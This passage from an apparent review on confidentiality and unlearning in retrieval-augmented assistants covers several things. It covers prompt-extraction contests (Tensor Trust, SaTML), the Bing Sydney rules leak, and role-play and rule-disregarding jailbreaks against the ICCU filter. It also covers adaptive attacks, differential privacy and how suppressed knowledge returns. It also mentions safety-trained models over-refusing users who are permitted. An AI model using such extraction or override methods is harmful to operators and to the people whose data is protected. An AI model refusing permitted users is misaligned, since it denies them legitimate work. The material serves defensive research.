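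The instruction worked about as well against indirect questions as against direct ones, which seems to conflict with the findings of Qi and colleagues. But the two studies measured different things. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues chose secrets that any outsider would recognise as sensitive, such as fraud, and counted a leak only when the assistant revealed the whole secret explicitly, so they would have missed strong hints. Qi and colleagues measured how much the answers conveyed of any retrieved document, and most of those documents contained nothing so obviously private. An instruction may work reasonably well only when the model can distinguish sensitive information from ordinary information.

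The acquaintance in the test did not use any knowledge of the instruction, so the 5.1% figure does not apply to an adaptive user. The retriever fetched documents containing secrets in about 62% of turns, with or without the instruction. In most conversations, the secret was therefore in the model's prompt, and the acquaintance failed to learn it only if the model did not reveal it.

### Contests to guard a secret

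Two public contests gave large numbers of people a reason to defeat instructions of this kind. Tensor Trust, an online game that Sam Toyer and colleagues launched in 2023, gave each player an imaginary bank account guarded by a language model. The player chose a secret access code and wrote the text that surrounded a visitor's message in the prompt. The model was supposed to grant access only to a visitor who typed the code. Other players could steal the money by extracting the code or by getting the model to grant access without it.

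Players produced well over 100,000 attacks. Toyer and colleagues turned some of them into tests for other models, many of which were vulnerable. Some of the strategies also worked on commercial applications that had little in common with the game. An operator therefore can't assume that an unusual product is safe just because nobody has attacked it before.

Defenders had more tools in a capture-the-flag contest at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Each team had to protect a short random code in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. Besides writing instructions, teams could add a program and a second language model to check answers before they reached the attacker. They also had to keep the model useful, because otherwise it could protect the code by refusing every request.

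Attackers broke all 44 accepted defences at least once, in a contest that produced about 137,000 conversations. Counting a defence as broken after one failure in thousands of conversations is a severe standard, but it is appropriate for a secret that matters only until the first leak, such as the closure of an office. Many people with time to experiment found weaknesses the defenders had not anticipated. The models are now several generations old, so the contest is better evidence of how to test a defence than of how current models would perform.

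### Failures in deployed assistants

A model revealing something despite an instruction is a different failure from a system giving a user access to the wrong files. News reports about leaking assistants often concern access failures, which better instructions would not have fixed.

In February 2023, soon after Microsoft released the chatbot in its Bing search engine, users persuaded the chatbot to reveal its hidden rules, including a rule against disclosing its internal codename, Sydney. Microsoft told *The Verge* that the rules were genuine. The leak was embarrassing but exposed no customer's data. Some platforms have since acknowledged similar prompt leaks found by Yang and colleagues.

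The best-known incident of 2026 was of a different kind and involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's own emails and documents. Companies can label an email as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing it. In January, Microsoft discovered that Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders anyway. Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

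Microsoft attributed the problem to an error in its code. It told ITPro that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see", because the emails were the user's own (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). A notice about the problem appeared on an NHS England support page. Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, cites the BBC's report that the NHS said no patient data had been exposed.

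In this case, the failure was in the software that should have kept the emails out of the model's prompt, so the incident is no evidence about how well models follow confidentiality instructions. It does show that controls outside the model can also fail. But this fault had a specific cause that Microsoft could find and correct, unlike a model's susceptibility to persuasion.

A test after the correction found a smaller weakness. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Copilot Chat, when asked about a fictitious project, replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The policy protected the email's text, but the reply revealed that the email existed. If a project were called "Leeds closure", confirming that an internal email mentioned it would be enough to reveal the plan.

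Permissions can also be too broad, even when all the software works. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts worry about how much this includes. If the Leeds memo is in a folder that the whole company can open, an assistant can show it to any employee without violating any permissions, whereas previously the employee would have had to know where to look.

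### What carries over to knowledge in the parameters

Some of this evidence also applies to the novel. In both cases, an instruction conflicts with the user's request, and a model that readily follows instructions may follow either. The weakness against ordinary-looking questions applies only partly, because an instruction against revealing raw text leaves it unclear whether a paraphrase is allowed, whereas an unlearning entry can ban the whole subject of *The Salt Ledger*. A polite question about the heroine's fate plainly falls under that ban, if the retriever finds the entry.

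That condition reverses the role of retrieval. Let *r* be the probability that the retriever finds the relevant text, and *c* the probability that the model then gives away the memo despite its instruction. For the novel, let *a* be the probability that the model answers without the entry, and *b* the probability that it answers with it. The chances of a leak are

$$L_{\text{memo}}=r\,c,\qquad L_{\text{novel}}=(1-r)\,a+r\,b$$

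A failed retrieval protects the memo but exposes the novel, because the entry can suppress the novel only when it is retrieved. Suppose that *a* is 95% and *b* is 1%, roughly as in the results for ordinary questions, and that a stricter similarity threshold reduces *r* from 99% to 50%. The risk to the memo falls by about half, while the risk to the novel rises from 2% to 48%. The defence that Qi and colleagues found strongest for documents could therefore ruin an unlearning scheme. A scheme that uses embeddings may still need a threshold to decide when a question matches none of its entries.

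Defences that act on the stored text don't transfer to a novel the model has memorised. Rewriting every document in the store would leave the model's memory of the novel unchanged, and an instruction to summarise retrieved passages wouldn't apply, because no passage from the novel would be retrieved. Query blocking could still help, because it filters questions regardless of where the answers are stored.

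The numbers transfer least well, because models can copy text in the prompt almost perfectly but may have memorized only part of a book and fill in the rest with invented text. A test of leakage from the parameters also has to establish what the model had learned. With the Harry Potter collection, an answer that resembles a stored document may have come from GPT-4o's training instead, since the model could probably answer many questions about the books without any retrieved text.

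## Which defences still hold when the user knows them?

An operator who can't rely on a model to obey a confidentiality instruction can use software outside the model to protect the secret. The software can screen the question before the model answers it, check the answer before the user reads it, or withhold the secret from the model. Knowing about these defences helps a user defeat some of them much more than others.

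### Screening the question

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simple prompts and filters could match methods that change a model's parameters. The simplest was a short prompt that told the model to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books, and not to reveal that it had unlearned anything. GPT-4 scored the answers to 300 questions for familiarity with the books. The prompt halved Llama-2-7b's score, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on an unrelated common-sense test from 57.7% to 18.9%. Larger models followed the prompt better.

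A similar prompt had no effect on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them.

Filters did better in a test by Thaker and colleagues on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A small model judged whether each question would suit an ordinary college exam. If not, the system instructed the answering model to give a random wrong answer. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The score on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 58.1% to 56.6%.

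These tests assumed an "honest but curious" user, who asks plainly about the hidden subject but doesn't try to break the protection or learn from earlier answers. The results are therefore a baseline for ordinary use and don't show whether the defences hold against users who adapt.

### ICCU: readable rules and a verdict

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a much stronger filter. The filter starts from a forget set, such as a list of questions about hazardous biology. ICCU computes an embedding for each item and clusters items with similar meanings. A language model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes one rule describing what the items have in common, for example that the user is asking for detailed instructions for making dangerous biological or chemical agents. The operator keeps the rules and the centre of each cluster (its centroid), and can delete the original items.

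When a user asks a question *x*, ICCU measures how far its embedding *e<sub>x</sub>* lies from the nearest centroid:

$$d(x)=\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\big(1-\langle e_x,c\rangle\big)$$

𝒞 is the set of centroids, and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. If *d*(*x*) is above a threshold, the system answers as usual. Otherwise, a language model reads the rules of the three nearest clusters and decides whether the question matches any of them.

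Pan and Wang tested two ways of using this verdict. In the filter version, the system refuses if there is a match, without generating an answer. In the single-call version, the model writes a verdict and a draft answer together, and a program replaces the draft with a refusal if the verdict is yes. In both versions, the model only has to classify the question, and ordinary software withholds the answer. An unlearning entry, by contrast, depends on the model obeying a prohibition while it writes the answer.

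The table shows the percentage of questions that each system refused. A good filter refuses nearly all the hazardous questions and almost none of the MMLU questions.

| Model and filter | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, prompt-based filter from 2024 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, ICCU filter | 96.0 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, ICCU single call | 91.1 | 88.8 | 96.6 | 2.8 |
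| Llama 3 8B, prompt-based filter from 2024 | 39.5 | 63.7 | 32.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ICCU filter | 96.8 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 3.1 |

The ICCU filter refused over 93% of the questions in every hazardous set and under 4% of those in MMLU. Both of its stages, a distance check and a language model judge, contribute to this result. When Pan and Wang removed the distance check and let the language model judge every question, it refused 27.4% of MMLU questions.

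The hazardous questions in the test seem to be the same ones used to build ICCU's clusters and set its threshold, which makes the task easier. The results for reworded questions about the TOFU authors are more reassuring, because ICCU still refused 94% to 95% of them. It also refused at least 94.5% of questions translated into Russian. A classifier of the kind Thaker and colleagues proposed refused every forbidden question in English but only 11% to 20% in Russian. A user who knew that this classifier was trained on English examples could usually get past it by asking in Russian.

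After 20 requests, ICCU had 400 rules, but its refusal rate for each earlier request had changed by at most two percentage points. ICCU was less reliable in Chinese, where it refused about 30% of permitted questions.

### What ICCU's adversary knew

Pan and Wang also surrounded each TOFU question with hostile text. One version asked the model to play a character without restrictions, and the other ordered it to disregard its rules. The table shows the refusal rates for the filter version on Llama 3 8B.

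| Authors to forget | No attack | Role-play | Command to disregard rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.5% | 95.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 | 92.5% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

The attacks made almost no difference. With two authors there were only 40 questions, so the fall from 97.5% to 95% was a single question. Pan and Wang explain that ICCU checks what the user requests, and the added text changes only how they request it.

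However, both attacks were fixed texts that used nothing specific to ICCU, such as its rules, centroids or threshold, and they did not change after a refusal. Pan and Wang don't specify what their adversary knows, but an adversary who knew the rules did not use them in these tests. The results are comparable to those for stock jailbreaks against Wang and colleagues' scheme, and there is no counterpart to the exposure experiment.

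A user who learned an ICCU rule would find out what the operator had forbidden, but the rule would not give them an answer. They would still have to get past the distance check or change the verdict. An indirect question might get past the distance check, since a question far from every centroid never reaches the rules. The verdict comes from a language model that reads the user's text, so the user could still persuade it. The filter also allows an answer when the verdict is unreadable. An operator could easily reverse this default, but the filter would then refuse some harmless questions.

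Response times could also help a user find the limits of the filter. In Pan and Wang's tests, ICCU took an average of 45 milliseconds on an MMLU question but 116 to 204 milliseconds on a hazardous one, because it sends only questions near a centroid to the language model. Variation in network speed may hide this difference, and an operator could add a delay to make the times equal. No one has measured how often attacks on these weaknesses succeed, so ICCU's resistance to an informed user is unknown.

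### Checking the answer

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it and blocks it if it contains confidential information. It can catch a leak regardless of how the user obtained it. A command that makes the answering model leak does not automatically get past a separate filter.

Thaker and colleagues tested several output filters on TOFU. When GPT-4 checked each answer for information about a list of forbidden authors, the system withheld 92% to 97.5% of the answers it should have, and still answered more than 99% of the permitted questions correctly. Llama-2-7b was a much worse filter. With ten forbidden authors, it blocked nearly everything, and the system answered only 9.9% of permitted questions correctly.

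A simple search for the authors' names blocked 92% to 100% of forbidden answers and no permitted ones. It worked well because nearly every TOFU question is about one named author. An adaptive user would try to get an answer without the name.

The filter also needs the user's question as input. Thaker and colleagues could not use output filters on WMDP because a single-letter answer contains nothing to judge. The same problem would arise if a reader asked whether the heroine of *The Salt Ledger* drowns and the assistant replied "Yes". Including the question could let the filter catch this, but the user's text could then influence the filter too.

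In the tests with disguised requests for stored documents, a substantial share of the text still got past an output filter. Such a filter is most dependable when the secret has one exact form, such as a password, though it must still recognise versions with extra spaces or in another code. A secret such as an office closure is harder to filter because people can describe it in many ways.

### Training the model to withhold

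Training can make a model refuse without being told to in the prompt. A user then has no prohibition to extract, but can still try different questions. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is one such approach.

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) studied models that translate questions into database queries and must refuse when the user's role doesn't allow access to the data. It compared prompting, a separate step to verify permission, and fine-tuning. Verification made refusals more precise, and fine-tuning helped the model apply permissions without an external check. But the models still faced a trade-off between preventing leaks and answering legitimate requests. *Permit* (2026) describes a similar problem with general safety training, which can make a model equally cautious with users who have different levels of permission. An assistant trained this way might refuse to discuss Leeds with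 the manager who wrote the memo.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences, including special prompts and further training, with attacks adapted to each design. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found near-zero attack success. A good result against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence for any defence that depends on a model's judgement.

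### How to test a defence fairly

Xu and colleagues recommend testing each control against an attacker who knows every detail of it that isn't secret. For ICCU, this would include the method, the model that gives the verdict, its prompt and how the operator sets the threshold. The operator could reasonably withhold passwords and cryptographic keys. The wording of a rule or an unlearning entry is harder to classify, so the tester should try the attack with and without it and report both results.

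Xu and colleagues found that few RAG defences had been tested against attackers who knew about them. They also found that only two of 56 defence papers dealt with an attacker whose targets were not fixed in advance, such as someone who explores a store through many questions.

The tester also needs to be able to retry. They should see each refusal, change their approach and continue until they reach a limit that the report states. Suppose the test includes *N* secrets, and let *L<sub>a</sub>*(*n*) be the share of them that strategy *a* extracts within *n* attempts each. The result to report is

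$$L_{\max}(n)=\max_{a\in A} L_a(n)$$

where *A* is the set of strategies the tester tried. An average would reward the operator for including feeble attacks. If three strategies extract 4, 11 and 35 of 100 secrets, their average is about 17%, but the worst case is 35%. A user who can try all three would get at least 35 secrets and possibly as many as 50, so the report should also give the number that at least one strategy extracted.

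Even this worst case covers only the attacks in the test. A stronger attacker might do better, so the report should describe the testers' knowledge, access and effort. Xu and colleagues also ask for measures of usefulness, delay and uncertainty. Measuring usefulness is essential because a system that refuses every question will pass any test for leaks.

It also helps to run the same attacks on a copy of the system that never had the secrets. Any leaks a judge finds there must be lucky guesses or the judge's mistakes, so the tester can estimate how many of the apparent leaks from the real system have the same explanation.

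### Checking permission before retrieval

A permission check can prevent a leak without judging the question or the answer. Write 𝒟<sub>u</sub> for the documents that user *u* may read. If the retriever searches only these, the answer is

$$y=F(q,R(q,\mathcal{D}_u),P)$$

where *F* is the model, *R* is the retriever, *q* is the question and *P* is the instruction prompt. For an employee without access to the Leeds memo, the memo appears nowhere on the right-hand side. Changing it cannot change the answer, provided that the model didn't learn its contents in training and no other permitted document reveals them. This satisfies non-interference. An employee gains nothing from knowing how the check works unless they can also obtain somebody else's access.

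The system has to check access before it ranks documents. According to *Permit*, RAG systems often enforce access by filtering the documents they have already retrieved or by removing sensitive fields from the answer. Suppose the retriever picks the best five passages from the whole store and then discards those the employee isn't allowed to read. If the memo takes one of the five places, it displaces a permitted passage, which may change the employee's answer. The effect is small, but it can reveal that a hidden document about Leeds exists.

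Links between documents also need permission checks. Xu and colleagues describe a system that stores knowledge as a graph and checks permission at each step from one item to the next. Without these checks, the retriever could follow a link from a harmless item to a restricted one.

The main drawback is that the assistant can no longer use the memo to help employees who aren't allowed to read it, so it will keep recommending Leeds to them. The managers can avoid this by giving the booking system a separate fact, such as "no bookings in Leeds after February", but they are then choosing to disclose that fact.

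Few published studies seem to measure how often permission checks fail in working RAG systems. Bugs and overly broad permissions can defeat these checks, but engineers can test for both without having to anticipate every sentence a user might write.

### Deleting and sanitising documents

Deleting the memo from the store protects it from everyone, including users with permission, because no question can then retrieve it from there. The operator must also remove its embeddings, cached answers, summaries and copies in other folders. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by RoyChowdhury and colleagues in which Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted. A user who knew about such leftovers could ask about the document after its deletion, so a test should do this too.

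An operator who needs only part of a document can sanitise it by removing or replacing private facts before the model reads it. A medical assistant, for example, might receive a patient's symptoms and treatment without the patient's name or address. The model then can't reveal the name or address from that passage, however the user asks.

The guarantee covers only what the operator removed. If the Leeds memo loses the word "Leeds" but still mentions the company's only office beside a canal, most employees can work out the city. A user who knows which categories of fact are missing can look for other clues to them and combine the passage with information from other sources. Removing more clues makes the passage safer but less useful.

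Sanitising methods are hard to compare because studies measure leaks differently. Some count personal details, others measure exact copies of text, and others test whether an attacker can tell that a document is in the store. Xu and colleagues conclude that the severity of leaks can't be compared across these studies.

### Differentially private retrieval

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect what users see. Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of a store that differ in a single document, and let *M* be the system that answers from it. The system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

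$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The parameter ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much more probable the document can make any output, and δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. When both are zero, the document makes no difference, as non-interference requires. When ε is 1, the document can make an output up to about 2.7 times as probable, and when ε is 10, up to about 22,000 times.

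Suppose an employee tries to tell from one answer whether the store contains the Leeds memo. They can be wrong by seeing a memo that isn't there or by missing one that is. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of private RAG systems, gives the limits on these two error rates. If the rates are equal and δ is zero, each must be at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

With ε = 1, the employee will be wrong at least 27% of the time. With ε = 10, the minimum is 0.0045%, so the employee could be right almost every time. Real attacks may be much less accurate, but at ε = 10 the mathematical guarantee alone offers little protection.

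DPSparseVoteRAG, by Koga and colleagues, is a RAG system that meets the definition of differential privacy. It divides the retrieved documents into random groups and runs the model once on each group. Each group votes for the next token, and the system adds random noise before choosing the winner. Because each document belongs to only one group, it can change at most one vote. To save its privacy budget, the system first makes a noisy check on whether the groups agree with the token the model would choose without any documents, and it holds a private vote only when they don't.

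This works best for facts that many documents support. If only the memo mentions the Leeds closure, one group will vote against booking a room there and the others will probably outvote it. The method protects the secret by making the assistant ignore it, even when answering the managers.

*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) measured the loss in performance on the Enron emails with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better.

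| System | Perplexity | Leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 3.31 | 0 |
| Ordinary RAG | 2.87 | 13 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 1 | 42.17 | 0 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 5 | 4.22 | 0 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 10 | 2.96 | 0 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 20 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Random projection | 2.89 | 0 |

At ε = 1 and ε = 5, the private system predicted text worse than the model did with no documents. It became useful at ε = 10, where the formal guarantee is weak but the attack still extracted nothing. The paper's own method, random projection, did almost as well as ordinary RAG and leaked nothing under the particular attacks tested, though a better attack could overturn that result.

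Other systems work with a smaller privacy budget. DP-KSA uses the documents to choose keywords privately, then has the model answer from the keywords alone. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested it with Llama 3.2 3B and measured the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The score was 21.67 without retrieval and 25.18 at ε = 8. At the stricter setting of ε = 2, it was 22.55, a gain of less than one point over no retrieval.

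### Why the number of questions matters

The definition of differential privacy already assumes that the attacker knows the design, so an adaptive user gains nothing by learning it. They do gain from asking more questions. If each answer has its own budget ε<sub>q</sub>, the total after *T* answers can be as high as

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}\le T\,\varepsilon_q$$

In an example from Zhang's survey, 100 answers with a budget of 10 each give a bound of 1,000, and more careful accounting hardly reduces it. A guarantee for a single answer therefore doesn't protect against a user who keeps trying.

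*Private-RAG* (2025) sets one privacy budget for a whole series of questions. Its method, MURAG, also gives each document its own budget and uses a privacy filter to stop the system from using a document before its total privacy loss exceeds that budget. *ScoreShield* (2026) cites a test in which this approach answered 100 questions under a total ε of 10. But Zhang notes that MURAG's reported budget allowed each document to be used only once. A memo that many employees ask about would quickly become unavailable to all of them, and a hostile user could deliberately exhaust its budget.

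DP-SynRAG uses its privacy budget once, to generate synthetic documents from the real ones before anyone asks a question. Users can then ask as many questions as they like with no further loss of privacy, as long as the system never consults the originals. Its reported ε is 10. No user can retrieve details that the synthetic documents leave out.

These systems usually limit the effect of one document, but a patient may have many, so the guarantee is weaker for such a patient. By the general formula in Zhang's survey, a document-level ε of 10 becomes a bound of 200 for a patient with twenty records. Merging each patient's records into one document would avoid this, but the operator would need to know which records belong to which patient, and retrieval might get worse.

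Many assistants display the passages behind an answer, which breaks the differential privacy guarantee. If a memo isn't in the store, the probability that the system displays it is zero. The guarantee therefore requires that this probability be at most δ when the memo is in the store, whatever the value of ε. An assistant that always shows its sources exceeds this limit as soon as it retrieves the memo.

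### Matching the defence to the secret's location

Permission checks, deletion, sanitising and private retrieval all control what comes out of the store, but none of them changes what the model learned in training.

If a secret is in a model's parameters, a permission check can protect it only by denying the user access to that model. The operator could send most readers to a model that never learned from *The Salt Ledger* and reserve the original for those with permission. This requires a second model, and it fails if readers can use the original elsewhere. A company should therefore keep its confidential files in the retrieval store, where it can set permissions for each document. If it trains a model on them instead, anyone who can use the model may be able to extract something from any of the files.

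| Defence | Leeds memo, in the store | *The Salt Ledger*, in the parameters | What a user gains by knowing the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality instruction | Reduces leaks | Hides the plot from ordinary questions if the retriever finds the entry | Can write an override |
| Question filter | Blocks open requests to copy, but may miss ordinary questions | Blocks most direct questions | Can ask indirectly or try to change the verdict |
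| Output filter | Catches recognisable leaks | Catches recognisable leaks | Can seek an answer in a form that the filter misses |
| Permission check before retrieval | Keeps the memo from the model for users without access | No effect, unless it denies them the model | Nothing without another person's access |
| Sanitising | Protects the facts removed, but not clues to them | No effect | Can look for the remaining clues |
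| Deletion from the store | Removes the memo for everyone if no copies remain | No effect on the plot, and deleting the unlearning entry exposes it | Can look for leftover copies |
| Differentially private retrieval | Limits the effect of each document | No effect | Nothing from the design, but more from each further question |

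## Does suppression by instruction count as unlearning?

An unlearning entry hides the ending of *The Salt Ledger* from readers who ask ordinary questions about it. Wang and colleagues call this unlearning because the model's answers change almost completely once the entry is in the store. A stricter test compares the system with a model that was never trained on the book.

### Compared with a model that never read the book

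Let *k* be the entry, θ the parameters of the original model and θ<sub>R</sub> those of a model retrained without the novel. For the two systems to give the same answers, it would have to be true that

$$p_\theta(y\mid x,k)\approx p_{\theta_R}(y\mid x)$$

for every question *x* and every answer *y*. This already fails on ordinary questions, because a retrained model would have no reason to refuse them. Under a successful override the difference is more serious, because the suppressed model can give the true ending and the retrained one can only guess.

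The left-hand side also depends on *k* being in the prompt. Without *k*, the expression becomes *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), which describes the original model. This happens whenever somebody reaches the model another way, such as through a second application in the same firm that doesn't search the store. If the weights are public, as they are for Llama 2, a firm that suppresses the novel in its own assistant changes nothing for anyone who downloads the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the model retains the knowledge.

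*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* divides unlearning into three levels. Behavioural suppression stops the model from giving the unwanted answers under standard prompts. Representation-level attenuation weakens the traces inside the model but may leave enough for partial recovery. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the data, and the survey found no method that achieves this. An unlearning entry belongs to the first level because it leaves the stored traces unchanged.

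### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can disclose that an entry exists. Suppose that 1% of the novels readers ask about have entries, and that the assistant refuses 99% of questions about those novels and 0.1% of questions about the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a refused novel has an entry is

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.99}{0.01\times 0.99+0.99\times 0.001}\approx 0.91$$

One refusal raises the probability from 1% to 91%. A reader with a list of titles could therefore work out which authors had complained. This is worse for people who have asked a company to forget them, because a stranger could test a list of names and learn who made that request. A retrained model would not reveal this information through its refusals.

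When the suppressed knowledge is dangerous, a refusal can itself help an attacker. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that if a model refuses to describe how to make a particular chemical, a malicious user can infer which recipes are worth pursuing.

The operator can avoid the signal by refusing a whole category. An assistant that gives out nobody's home address reveals nothing about who complained and needs no entry for any particular person. This doesn't work for novels, because an assistant that refused to discuss any of them would be useless to readers.

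### A second copy of the data

The entry for a training sample contains the record itself, such as the woman's contact details in Wang and colleagues' example, so the provider responds to a request to forget her by making a new copy of her data. Whenever a question retrieves the entry, the system sends that copy to the model, which another company may run.

This could leave her worse off. Before the request, her address was one of a huge number of details in the training data, and the model might not have been able to reproduce it. Afterwards, the exact address is in the prompt, and only the instruction prevents the model from revealing it. Models can copy text from a prompt almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to in-context unlearning, saying that it stores sensitive examples and so increases the risk of privacy leaks.

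The provider could reduce the risk by treating the woman as a concept and storing only her name with the prohibition. Most questions about her would contain her name, so the retriever would probably still find the entry. Companies that send marketing similarly keep a list of people who have opted out, with just enough detail to recognise them. Wang and colleagues did not test such an entry for samples.

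### What the scheme offers

Wang and colleagues propose behavioural unlearning as one component of privacy protection and copyright control, to complement other methods, not replace them. It has real advantages in that role.

Suppression by instruction is quick to set up, and the setup time doesn't grow with the size of the model. Setting up five concepts took 61 to 63 seconds on versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Time rose in proportion to the number of concepts, at about 13.3 seconds each, so a thousand complaints, at one concept each, would take under four hours. The method also works on closed models, where the firm can't edit the parameters.

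An operator can also reverse the suppression, although Wang and colleagues don't make this point. Deleting the entry restores the earlier behaviour exactly, while undoing an edit to the parameters requires a saved copy of the old model. This is useful while a complaint is still in dispute. If the novelist withdraws her objection, the assistant can discuss her book the same day. If she turns out to be right, the entry has limited the harm while the vendor trains a model without the book. But anyone who can delete from the store can remove the protection, by mistake or on purpose.

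### Why removed knowledge can return through the prompt

Retraining would remove the novel from the parameters, but even this may not stop a model from producing what the operator wants to prevent. Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, base their argument on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task or concept from its prompt. They call the return of forgotten knowledge by this route *ununlearning*. If *M* is the original model, *M̂* the unlearned one and *X̂* the forbidden material, then for a suitable prompt

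$$M(\hat X)\approx \hat M(\text{prompt}+\hat X)$$

The paper's main example is a model that must not reason about tigers. It knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a tiger is a big, striped cat. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise a zebra, so removing those would damage permitted uses. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about it again. Chemistry has the same problem, because a model that can help with school essays retains knowledge that also has dangerous uses.

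Since no unlearning method can do better than exact unlearning, Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters on questions and answers. They doubt that filters can be complete either, because whether a request is harmful may depend on its context, and a user can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless.

The argument is strong for knowledge that a model can derive from other things it knows, but much weaker for arbitrary facts. A model can't infer a stranger's address or the ending of an unpublished novel from general knowledge, so a user would have to know such a fact already to restore it through the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to content regulation and exclude unlearning for privacy.

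However, retrieval can restore any fact without effort from the user. Suppose the vendor retrains its model without *The Salt Ledger*, but the assistant's store contains a review that describes the ending. The retriever adds the review to the prompt, and the retrained model can use it to answer. An operator who wants to keep the ending hidden has to control both the model and the store.

Wang and colleagues claim that their scheme resists ununlearning, but they tested it by rephrasing the questions. A paraphrase doesn't supply any missing knowledge, so the test provides little evidence about the problem that Shumailov and colleagues describe.

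### Does editing the parameters solve the problem?

If an instruction leaves the knowledge in place, changing the model's parameters seems the obvious way to remove it. Gupta and colleagues compared both approaches in August 2026 on the TOFU benchmark, which uses invented authors.

Four of their methods train the model further. NPO makes the unwanted answers less probable than they were under the original model, and SimNPO is a simpler version of it. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the forget set. The other two methods, in-context unlearning and SPUL, do not change the model's parameters. SPUL puts a learned sequence of numbers before the question.

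Forget Quality, the main measure used for ordinary questions, compares the treated model with one trained only on the authors the treated model was supposed to keep. A score near 1 means a statistical test found little difference between the two models.

| Method | Forget Quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Leaks under hostile prompts, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
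| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| In-context unlearning | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
| No unlearning | not reported | not reported | not reported | 87.5% |

The Forget Quality scores of the two prompt-based methods fell almost to zero as the forget set grew, but part of this fall may be due to sample size. Forget Quality in TOFU is a *p*-value, so a larger sample makes the same difference easier to detect, and the test has 40 questions for two authors but 400 for twenty. SPUL's score on a related measure, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, hardly changed (0.717, 0.708 and 0.723). It may be that SPUL was unlike a retrained model from the start and the smaller test was too weak to detect this. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO passed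 even the largest test, which is good evidence that they come much closer to a retrained model on ordinary questions.

Most of that advantage disappeared under hostile prompts. NPO, the most resistant method, reduced leakage by only 14.7 percentage points, about a sixth of the original amount. SimNPO had a nearly perfect Forget Quality of 0.999 but still leaked in about three-quarters of cases. Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system-level instructions succeeded most often (82.5% to 90%), and multiple-choice questions least often (45% to 70%).

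These percentages are less precise than they look. Each average comes from 320 responses, but these cover only 40 questions about two authors, with each question asked in eight styles. The judge, another language model, counted a leak when its score exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person audited ten of its decisions and disputed three. In one, the judge gave 0.739 to an answer that got both parents' occupations wrong, and in another it gave 0.190 to an answer that revealed the correct fact. The errors partly cancelled, so the judge counted seven leaks and the person six, but ten hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate an error rate.

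More importantly, Gupta and colleagues report no leak rate for a model that never read about the two authors. Such a model would invent plausible answers, which this judge sometimes accepts. It would also have several chances, because the attacking model rewrote failed prompts. If its leak rate were 10%, the treated models would have kept most of what they were supposed to forget, but if it were 60%, much of their apparent leakage would be guesswork.

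The results also can't show whether editing parameters protects better than a retrieved instruction, because Wang and colleagues tested theirs with a different model, questions and judge. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same model against the same attackers, with a retrained model as the baseline.

### Why different tests disagree

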